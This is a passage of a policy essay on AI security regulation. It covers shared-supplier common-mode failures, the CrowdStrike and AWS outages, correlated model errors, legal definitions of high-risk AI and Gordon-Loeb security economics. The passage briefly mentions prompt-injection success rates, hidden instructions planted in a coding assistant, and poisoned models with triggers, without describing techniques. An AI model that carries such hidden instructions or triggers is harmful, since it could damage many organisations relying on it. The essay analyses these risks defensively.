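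Wider use can also cancel out better defences. The number of successful attacks is roughly the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate. In Gray Swan's general test, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, so three times as many of these 15-attempt attacks would produce more successes than before. But the safeguards on Opus 4.8's browser agent cut the success rate by a factor of 63, and attackers would need 63 times as many attempts to make up for that. Wider adoption therefore need not increase harm, particularly if deployers install the best available safeguards and limit what each agent can do.

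## Why shared AI suppliers can make many services fail together

If the hidden instructions in Amazon's altered programming assistant had run, one attacker could have damaged many organisations on the same day through a component they shared, which would have been a common-mode failure. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use the related term *algorithmic monoculture* for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, by analogy with farmland planted with a single crop. But services that use different algorithms can also fail together, for example because they run in the same data centre.

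### What two hospitals can share

| What they share | How both could fail | Would it help if one changed its AI company? |
|---|---|---|
| A model | An attack or error that works on one copy works on the other | Usually |
| Cloud hosting (computers rented over the internet) | The data centre stops, and every model in it stops too | Only if the new company uses a different cloud |
| Data | Both models learn from the same poisoned pages, or look things up in the same faulty drug list | Only if the new company's data are different |
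| Nothing, but their models behave alike | Both give the same wrong answer | Less than they might expect |

Two hospitals that each run Qwen on their own servers share a model but not a cloud provider. A power cut at one leaves the other working, but a hidden instruction that works on one copy of the model would probably work on both. If they instead rented two different models hosted in the same data centre, a power cut there would stop both, but the hidden instruction might work on only one.

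Services that share an AI model do not always make the same mistakes. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) tested whether shared components lead different decision-makers to fail the same people. Shared training data reliably had that effect, but the results for shared models were mixed and depended heavily on how developers had adapted the model to each task.

### Ten hospitals and one supplier

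Suppose ten hospitals each have a 1% chance per year of losing an AI system they depend on. In one case, each hospital uses a different supplier, and the suppliers fail independently. In the other, all ten use the same supplier, so either they all lose the system or none does.

| In one year | Ten separate suppliers | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of hospitals failing | 0.1 | 0.1 |
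| Chance that at least one fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1% |
| Expected harm, if harm grows with the square of the number failing | 0.109 | 1 |

The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, but with the shared supplier they occur in fewer years. If ten failures at once did exactly ten times as much harm as one, the public would have no reason to prefer either arrangement.

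The last row assumes that harm grows with the square of the number of services that fail, so ten failures do a hundred times as much harm as one. With one shared supplier, the expected harm is 0.01 × 100 = 1. With ten separate suppliers, it is the variance of the number of failures plus the square of the average number, or (10 × 0.01 × 0.99) + 0.1² = 0.109. To do no more expected harm than the separate suppliers, the shared supplier would need a yearly chance of failure of at most 0.109%, about a ninth of theirs.

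Harm grows faster than the number of failures when hospitals have limited room to cover for one another. Suppose each of the ten treats 100 emergency patients a day and could take 20 more. If one hospital closes for a day, the other nine have room for 180 patients, so all 100 get treated. If two close, 200 patients need the 160 spare places, and 40 go untreated. If all ten close, 1,000 go untreated. On these numbers, the expected number of untreated patients per year is about 0.18 with separate suppliers and 10 with a shared one, so the shared supplier would have to be about 54 times as reliable to match them. The square of the number failing is only an approximation, and here it understates the problem.

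In other cases, harm grows no faster than the number of failures. If an AI system that writes invoices fails at ten hospitals, the harm is ten times what it would be at one. A shared fault can even be quicker to fix than separate faults, because a single repair by the supplier may restore service for everyone.

The figure of 1 in 10²⁰ is also unrealistic. Ten hospitals in the same country share a power grid, a few telephone companies and probably an operating system, so their failures are never fully independent. Real choices lie between the two columns.

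### CrowdStrike and the Amazon outage

The best-documented common-mode failures come from ordinary computing. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, a program that watches large organisations' computers for attacks. The update was live for 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Windows computers that installed it crashed, and staff had to repair each one by hand. Doan and Day (2024), in *The worst IT catastrophe ever*, put the total at 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows computers running Falcon were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

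The outage also disrupted hospitals. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) had already been scanning hospitals' internet addresses to detect cyberattacks. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* reports that 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals with data showed disruptions immediately after the update. The team examined 1,098 affected services and classed 239 as directly involved in patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to medical scans. Most services recovered within six hours, but nearly 8% of the outages that the team timed lasted more than two days.

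Some of the failed services handled transfers of patients between hospitals, so the outage disrupted both the hospitals and the means of sending their patients elsewhere. In this way, harm can grow faster than the number of failures. But the scans could not detect whether staff found workarounds, and the study did not measure harm to patients. All the hospitals used Epic's record system, so the share affected may have been different among hospitals using other systems.

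Computers running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today’s Outage*. A hospital with mixed systems would therefore have kept some of its computers running. Falcon was itself a security measure, which complicates the case for making security compulsory. A law that led every hospital to buy the same approved product could prevent some kinds of failure but create a new common-mode failure.

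The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025 began with a fault in Virginia at 7.48 on a Monday morning, British time. Amazon's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to software that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. Amazon ran three independent copies of this software to prevent outages, but two of them interfered with each other. One was running late and replaced the current list of addresses with an old one, which another then deleted while clearing out old lists. Customers' programs could then find no address for the database, and the software could not repair the error without human help.

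Engineers restored the addresses in about two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half. Other Amazon services relied on the database, including the one that starts new rented computers. That service built up such a large backlog that it stopped making progress, and Amazon had no established procedure for that situation. The outage disrupted Zoom, Ticketmaster and smart mattresses, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *We Now Know What Caused the AWS Outage* (2025). It also cut off the messaging service Signal for hours, according to heise's *AWS Outage*.

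Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use those copies. But some users of Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service, could not run queries anywhere in the world for about an hour and a half, because Redshift checked their identities through a system in Virginia. AWS calls this dependence a defect, and a customer in another region would have had little chance of discovering it beforehand.

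Both outages are good precedents because AI services also receive central updates and run in large data centres. However, neither outage was an attack or began in an AI system.

### Do separately built models make the same mistakes?

A hospital might use one company's model to check another's, hoping that they will not both make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens across more than 350 models. In one set of results, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared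 with about 13% by chance.

Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them on different designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Agreement that close suggests some hidden common component. A customer who bought one model to check the other would have gained almost nothing.

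Suppose a hospital treats disagreement between two models as a warning. If the models give the same answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, the hospital gets a warning in only 40% of those cases, compared with two thirds if their errors were random. It still gets a warning whenever only one model is wrong. More accurate models also make fewer mistakes overall, so the number of shared mistakes can fall even as the proportion that are shared rises.

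Random guessing is a low baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and two students who had never met would also tend to choose the same ones. Mistakes in the answer key may contribute too, because two models that correctly answer a wrongly marked question are counted as sharing an error. That would affect the most accurate models most, since they make the fewest real errors.

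*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports still closer agreement among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. On 568 forecasting questions, the correlations between their errors were 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell in perfect step. The paper suggests that the models may be alike because they learned from much of the same internet text, received similar training from human feedback and have similar internal designs. But some of the correlation may reflect caution, because each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception.

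Researchers also disagree about how much monoculture matters without an attack. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a group can make worse decisions overall when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the alternative for each member alone. In a later, more sceptical paper, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that every employer or lender will reject the same person, and warn against relying on a quick analogy with crops.

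Their doubts concern decisions such as hiring and lending. The crop analogy fits attacks better, since an input that fools one model can fool every copy of it, much as a disease spreads through identical plants. But correlated mistakes do not show how easily attacks pass between different models. In Gray Swan's competition, some attacks passed between models and others did not.

### How few suppliers there are

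Figures on AI suppliers are unusually good in finance because supervisors ask firms for them. In 2024, three companies accounted for 73% of the times British financial firms named a cloud provider, 44% for model providers (up from 18% in 2022) and 33% for data providers, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). These percentages measure how often firms named a provider, not how much they used its models.

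The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, an international survey by Cambridge Judge Business School, found that 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's. The top three cloud companies served more than 80% of firms. OpenAI was also the most common choice among regulators, at 48%, so an outage at OpenAI could affect banks and some of their regulators at the same time.

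These percentages add up to far more than 100 because many firms use several models. At least a third must use both OpenAI and Google. Those firms may still lack a backup, since a bank that drafts letters with one model and writes code with the other does not have a substitute for either.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors threats to the financial system, reviewed this evidence in October 2025. It found that the market for specialised chips was the most concentrated part of the supply chain, followed closely by cloud services. Large technology companies are also combining chips, cloud and models into single packages, which can make it harder to replace any one part. Cheaper open-weight models can reduce dependence on these suppliers, because a bank can store and run the models itself.

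British firms rated only about 16% of their externally supplied AI uses as highly important to their business. This suggests that many banks could have lost an AI supplier in 2024 without serious trouble. The FSB found little evidence that authorities were examining in depth how easily firms could switch AI services. Without that information, a supervisor can see that many banks use the same supplier but not whether they depend on it. In August 2026, FSB chair Andrew Bailey called for preparation for severe scenarios in which many firms fail at once or a shared technology fails (ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

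### Better defences or fewer victims

Comiter's 2019 Belfer Center paper described a dilemma. If every company builds its own AI, an attack on one may not work on the others, but they can't draw on pooled money and expertise. If they all buy from one specialist, it can afford better protection, but a successful attack compromises every customer that uses the shared model. The paper compared this reliance on one supplier to Western governments' fear that the Chinese company Huawei might become the only supplier of telecommunications equipment. It advised regulators to prepare for both situations, because some industries would probably build their own AI and others would share a supplier.

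The ten-hospital calculation shows roughly when the specialist's extra protection is worth the risk. If harm grows with the square of the number of hospitals that fail, the specialist must suffer successful attacks about nine times less often than a hospital acting alone would. A reduction of that size is feasible, since Anthropic's safeguards cut successful attacks on Opus 4.8's browser agent by a factor of 63 in testing. Few hospitals could build comparable safeguards themselves.

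The calculation assumes, however, that attackers try equally hard in both cases. Somebody who can reach ten hospitals through one supplier has more reason to spend months on an attack than somebody who can reach only one hospital. The supplier's defences would have to improve by more than nine times to make up for this extra effort.

Many hospitals do not have the choice Comiter described. Building a leading general-purpose model costs so much that, according to the FSB, financial firms often have to choose between an outside model and no generative AI. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers, which protects it from a cloud outage, but it still shares the model's weaknesses with everyone else who downloaded it. Each hospital also has good reason to pick the best supplier for itself, even though its choice creates an externality by adding to the harm of a joint failure.

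### Would a second supplier help?

A law could require every hospital to keep a second supplier ready for its critical uses of AI. Suppose each supplier has a 1% chance of failing in a given year and their failures are independent. The chance of both failing in the same year is 0.01%, and the chance of both failing at the same time is even smaller. Having a second supplier would therefore make a total loss at least a hundred times less likely.

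Now suppose both suppliers rent computers from the same cloud company, and half of each supplier's 1% risk comes from that cloud. The chance of losing both is then about 0.5%, so paying for a second contract has only halved the hospital's risk. If the cloud accounts for nine tenths of the risk, the chance of losing both is about 0.9%, and the second contract cuts the risk by only about a tenth. The outages of September 2026 showed that leading AI services can go down together even when nobody can establish a common cause.

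A regulator could instead split the hospitals between two suppliers, five on each, so that no hospital has to pay for both. On the squared measure, this would reduce expected harm from 1 to about 0.5 if the suppliers were independent, or to about 0.75 if half of their risk came from a shared cloud. If one supplier failed, the five hospitals using the other would still be working and could take some of the affected hospitals' patients.

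Using different clouds may not be enough either. ARI notes that traffic from widely scattered data centres passes through a small number of internet exchange points, and that fibre-optic cables often follow the same routes as power lines. A storm or a digger could cut both. Banks have only limited information about their AI suppliers' own suppliers, and the FSB considers this one of the hardest areas to assess. A rule that only counted contracts would miss these shared dependencies. A better rule would require the hospital to find out what its two suppliers share and to show that it could keep working if the shared part failed.

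The reserve supplier also needs spare capacity. If ten hospitals switch to it within the same five minutes, it may become overloaded and fail. A contract that promises access without guaranteeing capacity would then be of little use.

A second supplier can also make other kinds of failure more likely. If both suppliers hold patient records and each has a 1% yearly chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak rises from 1% to nearly 2%. Staff also have to secure, test and update two connections instead of one. The FSB warns that relying on too many suppliers can make a firm's systems too complex to manage well. If a small hospital uses AI only to draft notes, typing them is probably a better fallback than a second AI supplier.

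Organisations can sometimes reduce common-mode failures without changing suppliers. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to a small group of customers first, it would have seen the crashes and known to stop. In the ten-hospital example, trying an update at one hospital first would limit an obvious failure to that hospital, cutting the squared harm from 100 to 1. But a poisoned model that behaves normally until a trigger appears could pass the trial and reach the other nine hospitals.

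## Which uses count as critical

A legislature that makes security compulsory has to specify which uses the duty covers, because second suppliers, staged updates and rehearsed fallbacks cost money, and few people would want the law to require them for a program that writes birthday messages. A test of severe harm to many people, or irreversible harm to some, is too general for an official who has to classify a particular system.

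### Six criteria

Irreversibility needs to be a separate criterion, alongside severity and the number of people exposed, because simply multiplying those two can mislead. If an AI system delays a million people by ten minutes each, they lose about 19 years between them. Two such delays would nearly equal the 40 years that someone might lose by dying early, yet hardly anyone would consider the delays as bad as the death. People can make up lost time, or a company can compensate them for it.

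How quickly an error causes harm matters because people need time to step in. A wrong benefit decision may take weeks to do most of its harm, and an appeal can sometimes stop that harm, but a wrong switching action on the grid can cut off homes before anyone has read the alarm.

A lack of substitutes makes an outage worse, but it matters less when an attacker manipulates a system unnoticed. A use can be critical even when nobody depends on it. San Francisco could manage without robotaxis, for example, but one delayed an ambulance there by 40 minutes.

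The last criterion is whether the people affected can refuse the use of AI. This affects who should decide how much risk is acceptable, though not how bad an injury is. Somebody who lets an AI program trade their savings has at least roughly accepted the risk, whereas a benefit claimant cannot take the claim to another office with different software. Inability to refuse is a better reason to make security compulsory than to call a use critical, though it could settle a borderline case.

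These six leave out the likelihood of disruption. Guidance from the European Commission (2025) on identifying critical entities, the organisations that provide Europe's essential services, encourages governments to consider both the size of a possible disruption and its probability. It gives particular weight to risks that cross sectors or borders. For attacks on AI, however, the probability depends partly on the defences. If a well-defended system were no longer classed as critical because an attack had become unlikely, its operator could stop paying for the defences. Likelihood is more useful for deciding how much protection a critical use needs.

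### Sector, function or capability

Critical uses are easiest to define by sector, because regulators already know which organisations are hospitals and which are water companies. But a rule for all AI in hospitals would cover a program that plans canteen menus and miss a consumer chatbot that gives medical advice, since the chatbot's maker is not a hospital.

A function test classifies a use by what the AI does, so it separates a menu planner from software that warns nurses about a deteriorating patient. However, somebody has to keep track of what each system does, which is difficult when staff use unapproved tools and suppliers add AI features in routine updates. The test can also miss the risk of many systems failing at once for the same reason. If every pharmacy in a country used the same model to process repeat prescriptions, one pharmacy's use might not look critical, but a simultaneous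 failure could leave many patients without medicine.

A third option is to regulate models above some level of capability, whatever people use them for. South Korea has a separate category of "high-performance AI" for systems trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). A US executive order of June 2026 also singles out "covered frontier models", though developers' participation is voluntary, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). A capability rule covers the developer, who can often fix a flaw for every customer at once, and officials can apply it without knowing how each customer uses the model.

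A threshold based on training computation can miss small models that do dangerous jobs. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter per example. A traffic-light model with a million parameters and ten million training examples would need about 6 × 10¹³ calculations, less than a trillionth of the Korean threshold. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation.

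Regulators can combine these approaches. ARI wants two US agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the standards agency NIST, to classify systems by how advanced they are, their intended use, the sector and the potential effect on health, safety and security. For deployers, classification should probably depend mostly on function, because it is closest to the harm. Regulators can use the sector to decide where to look first, and capability is most useful in rules for developers whose models have many customers.

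### Comiter's suitability test

In a Belfer Center paper, Comiter proposed that organisations test whether AI is suitable before they build a system. The test covers five things: the value the system adds, how easy it is to attack, the damage an attack would do, what would be lost by going without the system, and the alternatives to it. The result is a level of AI use, from full autonomy through various degrees of human oversight to no AI at all.

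Some systems are easy to attack even if their owner protects them perfectly. Comiter's example is military software that identifies an enemy's aircraft from their radar signatures. The enemy can work out an attack from recordings of its own aircraft, without stealing the training data.

Comiter's worked example is a social network's filter for extremist content. An attacker could get past it, but he argued that the worst result would be no worse than having no filter. Nothing else could check so many posts. He concluded that AI was suitable, provided the company did regular manual checks and increased human review after an attack.

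That conclusion seems right, but an attack could do more damage than the argument implies. A company that has dismissed its moderators because the filter worked well would be worse off after an attack than if it had never installed the filter. An attacker might also make the filter remove legitimate posts, such as evacuation notices during a flood. The test therefore needs repeating as people come to rely on a system.

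The next table applies the five questions to two imaginary systems.

| Question | Note-taking tool in an emergency department | Agent that can switch grid equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Clinicians type less | Power returns sooner after a fault |
| Ease of attack | Fairly easy if the tool also reads letters and messages from outside | Harder, though one altered manual might be enough |
| Damage | Usually one patient at a time | Thousands of homes could lose power within minutes |
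| Cost of going without | More time at the keyboard | Slower repairs, mostly on a few bad days a year |
| Alternatives | Typing, dictation or a human note-taker | Operators with their existing control software |
| Reasonable result | Use it, with a clinician approving each note | Let it propose actions that a person carries out |

An attacker could endanger patients by making the note-taking tool leave out penicillin allergies. If the department sees 200 patients a day and a tenth of them have the allergy, the tool would omit it from 20 notes a day. Even if clinicians caught nine in ten of these omissions, two incomplete notes a day would still enter the records, or about 60 a month, and another doctor might rely on one of them. Because an allergic reaction can kill, recording allergies is a critical use, even if most of the tool's work is not. The hospital could reduce this danger by keeping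 allergies in a separate list that the AI cannot change and that doctors must check before prescribing.

Comiter gave no formula for weighing the answers. His questions about AI's value and about what is lost by not using it overlap, and his idea of damage already includes the likelihood of an attack. A rough formula is *V* − *p* × *D*, where *V* is the yearly benefit over the best alternative without AI, *p* is the yearly chance of a successful attack, and *D* is the damage from such an attack.

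| Arrangement for the grid agent | *V* | *p* | *D* | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent switches equipment by itself | 10 | 2% | 1,000 | −10 |
| Agent proposes, and operators check properly | 7 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 2 |
| Agent proposes, and operators approve everything | 7 | 2% | 1,000 | −13 |
| No AI | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

With these invented numbers, human approval makes the agent worthwhile only if operators check its proposals. If they approve everything, the utility gets the risk of full autonomy with less of the benefit and would do better without AI.

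### How the law defines high-risk and high-impact AI

The European Union's AI Act has a category of "high-risk" systems. South Korea's AI Basic Act and guidance for US federal agencies both use the term "high-impact" but define it differently. The US definition comes from memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025.

| | EU: high-risk | South Korea: high-impact | US federal agencies: high-impact |
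|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a system in | It is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment; or it has a use listed in the Act's Annex III | It has a use in one of ten areas named in the law, and the risk is severe enough | Its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety |
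| What keeps a system out | For listed uses, it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | A person intervenes in the final decision | Its output is not a principal basis for such a decision |
| Who first decides | The developer | The company | The agency |

Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) traces the EU's two routes to Article 6 of the Act. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI framework act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* lists the Korean areas as energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear power, criminal investigation, hiring, loans, transport, public services and education. The government can add others by decree if they significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Korean companies that cannot classify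 a system can ask the science ministry to confirm its status, the law firm BKL notes.

All three definitions are broader than "critical use" in that they include harm to rights. An unfair hiring tool can be high-risk in Europe without endangering anyone's life. But the US guidance is much narrower in who it covers, since it applies only to federal agencies' own AI and not to a private hospital or utility.

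Whether an AI system in European infrastructure counts as critical depends largely on whether it is a "safety component". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, defines this as a component that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". A system used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the failure criterion can cover systems that at first seem unrelated to safety.

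Draft guidelines that the Commission published before the amendment define infrastructure uses more narrowly. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a system counts as high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity and its deployer is an organisation that a government has designated as a critical entity. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one water company but not at a neighbouring one. A designated company does not have to tell its AI supplier that it has been designated, though it can include the high-risk requirements in its purchasing documents.

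The draft also excludes AI used solely for cybersecurity from the infrastructure category. The CrowdStrike outage, in which a security product disrupted hospitals, is a reason to doubt this exclusion.

The Commission's examples are hard to reconcile. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* page, a system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about load, stability or shutdowns, but not if it flags the anomalies for a human operator to check, because it then only "enriches" the operator's decision. Many real products would fit both descriptions.

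Software that warns a grid control centre about a coming outage is also outside the category. The Service Desk reasons that it is one precaution among several and that a false warning would not cause an outage. But the software could also miss a real outage, and operators who have relied on it for years may no longer look for the signs themselves. Software that forecasts grid imbalances is excluded too, even though the page accepts that a malfunction could affect the grid's stability. Under the July definition, a regulator could argue that such a failure endangers people. The guidelines are not binding, so a court may eventually have to decide.

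### Three hard cases

Suppose a man with chest pain asks a general chatbot whether he needs an ambulance. If the chatbot is down, he can ring the emergency number, so an outage would probably do little harm. Manipulated answers could do much more harm. If 1,000 people a day ask about chest pain, 5% of them are having a heart attack, and a manipulated answer persuades a fifth of those 50 to wait, ten people a day will delay urgent treatment. By that reasoning, answering such questions is a critical use, even though society does not depend on the chatbot for it.

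The chatbot's status in Europe depends on how its developer describes it. Annex III includes systems for emergency patient triage, but it is unclear whether that covers people at home asking about their own symptoms. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general system counts as high-risk if its developer presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes those uses. If the developer clearly excluded medical emergencies in all its material, the chatbot's legal status might change, but frightened people would presumably still ask it about chest pain.

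Health care is a listed area in Korea, but a company might argue that the chatbot is not high-impact because the man makes the final decision himself. That argument would be weak, since he is asking because he cannot judge the danger. The US guidance would apply only if a federal agency, such as one that runs hospitals, used the chatbot in its own services.

The Australian interviewees reported no unapproved AI in safety-critical systems, but a control-room engineer could start asking an unapproved personal chatbot which alarm to deal with first. If a wrong answer could lead to a blackout, this is plainly a critical use. The EU classification, however, starts from the purpose the developer intended, which may have been office work. According to the Commission's draft, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose and so makes it high-risk can take on the developer's legal duties. It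 is less clear whether one engineer's secret use of a chatbot counts as a change by the company.

Korea's self-assessment system has a similar gap, because a company cannot assess a tool it does not know about. No definition can solve this on its own. A utility would have to find or block such tools, and it could reduce the danger by ensuring that no single person's advice, with or without AI, can lead directly to a risky switching action.

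The third case is a tool that only advises, but whose advice staff always follow. The US definition deals with it best, since advice that staff always follow is surely a principal basis for their decisions. Korea's exclusion for human intervention could exempt the tool if officials counted a click on "approve" as intervention. In Europe, the tool's status may depend on what it is used for. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains that a system that produces a specific recommendation cannot avoid the high-risk category on the grounds that its work is merely preparatory. A tool that recommends refusing a benefit would therefore remain high-risk. An advisory tool in a grid control centre might never enter the category, because it would lack a direct safety function under the draft guidelines.

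A utility could test whether staff still check the tool's advice by inserting wrong recommendations during an exercise and counting how many they reject. If operators reject 18 out of 20, their approval is a real safeguard, but if they reject only two, a regulator should treat the tool as though it acted by itself.

### Is the AI sector itself critical infrastructure?

In 2026 several US groups proposed protecting the AI industry as a whole, in addition to particular uses of its products. The federal government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and AI is not one of them. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) argued for designating data centres as critical infrastructure. In August Americans for Responsible Innovation went further, calling on the president to designate a sector covering model developers, data centres, makers of specialised chips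 and the services that deliver AI to customers.

US law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, public health or safety. ARI also applies four criteria that CISA proposed for recognising a new sector:

- its parts serve a common function;
- its disruption would be debilitating;
- existing rules do not manage its risks adequately;
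- it would benefit from the coordination that designation brings.

In 2024 the government turned down other candidates because it judged that space systems were already part of many sectors and that risks to the bioeconomy, which covers industries based on biology, were not distinctive enough. ARI argues that AI is different because no existing authority matches its risks, and because threats such as data poisoning and model theft have no parallel elsewhere. But AI is also part of many sectors, so the comparison with space is less favourable than ARI suggests. The evidence on disruption is also mixed. ARI shows that many important organisations use AI, but three leading services failed together in September 2026 without visible serious harm.

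Designating AI as critical infrastructure would require less of companies than the name suggests. ARI says it would subject the sector to a 2022 law that requires companies to report serious attacks to the government. Most of the other effects concern coordination and help. According to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, a lead agency would work with the industry, and companies could get free services such as help after an attack and current threat intelligence. Designation would not by itself set a minimum level of security for models or require a hospital to keep a fallback for its AI assistant. ARI separately asks Congress to help create enforceable standards.

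Former officials who spoke to CyberScoop expected the government to cover leading AI companies eventually, but they were less sure about creating a new sector. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, predicted a fight over which agency would lead it. He said a new programme, ANCHOR-CI, already lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. Adding companies this way would be a quicker way to reach the few suppliers whose failure could affect many critical uses, and the government would not have to decide whether every chip designer is critical.

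*AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026), published in The American Prospect, reports that AI industry groups spent months pushing for a designation that would let companies and federal law enforcement exchange more information about US citizens. Unnamed sources told the magazine that the designation's main effect would be more surveillance of people who criticise AI.

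Some evidence supports this fear. *Private Intelligence Firms Are Selling Dossiers on AI and Data Center Critics* (Boguslaw, 2026) describes private monitoring of people who oppose data centres. The American Prospect also found an Anthropic job advertisement that listed "activism" alongside terrorism and crime among the threats the new employee would track. This monitoring began without any designation, so refusing one would not stop it. But an official channel between companies and the police could make it more damaging, particularly if the government treated a protest at a data centre as a threat to critical infrastructure.

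The prediction that surveillance would be the main effect is much less certain. It rests on anonymous sources. ARI's plan for sharing intelligence concerns risks to the sector and applies only "as permitted by law". To meet the objection, a president could limit the exchange to technical details of attacks and exclude information about lawful protest.

The claim that designation would serve the industry has better support, because the benefits ARI lists include financing and faster permits for building AI infrastructure. Faster permits could give residents less time to object to a data centre, and they would not stop an attacker from altering a manual in a grid control room.

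## Why voluntary security may fall short

Hospitals and AI companies have their own reasons to protect critical uses of AI. A hospital does not want its scan-reading software to miss tumours, and a developer does not want customers to hear that attackers can hijack its product. The case for a law depends on those reasons sometimes being too weak.

Economists have three reasons to doubt that voluntary security measures are enough. Part of the loss from an attack falls on people outside the organisation attacked, buyers cannot see how secure a product is, and one organisation's protection is worth less when its partners have none. There is also an ethical argument that even a careful company may have no right to decide alone how much risk strangers should bear.

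### When other people bear the loss

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend on protection if it wants to minimise its own costs. Their model is still a widely used benchmark, according to ActiveCyber (2026). It starts with *v*, the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra. In the simplest version, spending *z* dollars lowers that chance to

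*S*(*z*) = *v* / (α*z* + 1)

where α measures how much protection each dollar buys. Take an AI system with *v* = 0.5 and α = 0.00001, and a firm that would lose $10 million in a successful attack. Assume that somebody is certain to attack. (In the model, the loss is already multiplied by the chance of an attack, so if that chance were one half, the same figure would represent an actual loss of $20 million.)

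With no extra spending, the firm's expected loss is $5 million. The first $100,000 of security halves the chance of success to 25% and saves $2.5 million. The next $100,000 lowers it to 16.7% and saves about $830,000. The firm should stop when one more dollar of security saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. For a loss of *L*, that happens when *v*α*L* / (α*z* + 1)² = 1, which gives

*z** = (√(*v*α*L*) − 1) / α

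Here *v*α*L* is 50 and its square root is about 7.07, so the firm spends about $0.61 million. The attack then has a 7.1% chance of succeeding (0.5 / 7.07).

Suppose the same attack would also cost patients and other outsiders $90 million. The total loss is then $100 million, *v*α*L* is 500, and its square root is about 22.4. The best level of spending for everyone combined is about $2.14 million, which leaves a 2.2% chance that the attack succeeds.

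| | Firm counts only its own loss | Firm counts everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Security spending | $0.61m | $2.14m |
| Chance that the attack succeeds | 7.1% | 2.2% |
| Firm's expected cost, including security | $1.31m | $2.36m |
| Expected loss to others | $6.36m | $2.01m |
| Total | $7.68m | $4.37m |

The extra security would save other people about $4.35 million but leave the firm about $1.05 million worse off. Even a careful, well-informed firm could stop at $0.61 million, because the next dollar spent would reduce its own expected loss by only $1 and other people's by $9.

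Evidence from banking suggests that companies protect their systems better when they are liable for the losses. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) compares how countries dealt with disputed withdrawals from cash machines. In the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually had epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security, because they spent the money more effectively. This suggests that laws should not simply require larger security budgets.

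A firm's own losses may be heavy enough to make a law unnecessary. If outsiders would lose only $1 million on top of the firm's $10 million, the best amount to spend on security rises from $0.61 million to $0.64 million, which hardly justifies regulation. The case for regulation therefore depends on how much of the harm falls outside the firm. That share is probably small when an attacker steals a company's trade secrets and large when a manipulated system endangers patients. When a stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance in San Francisco, any resulting harm fell mainly on the patient.

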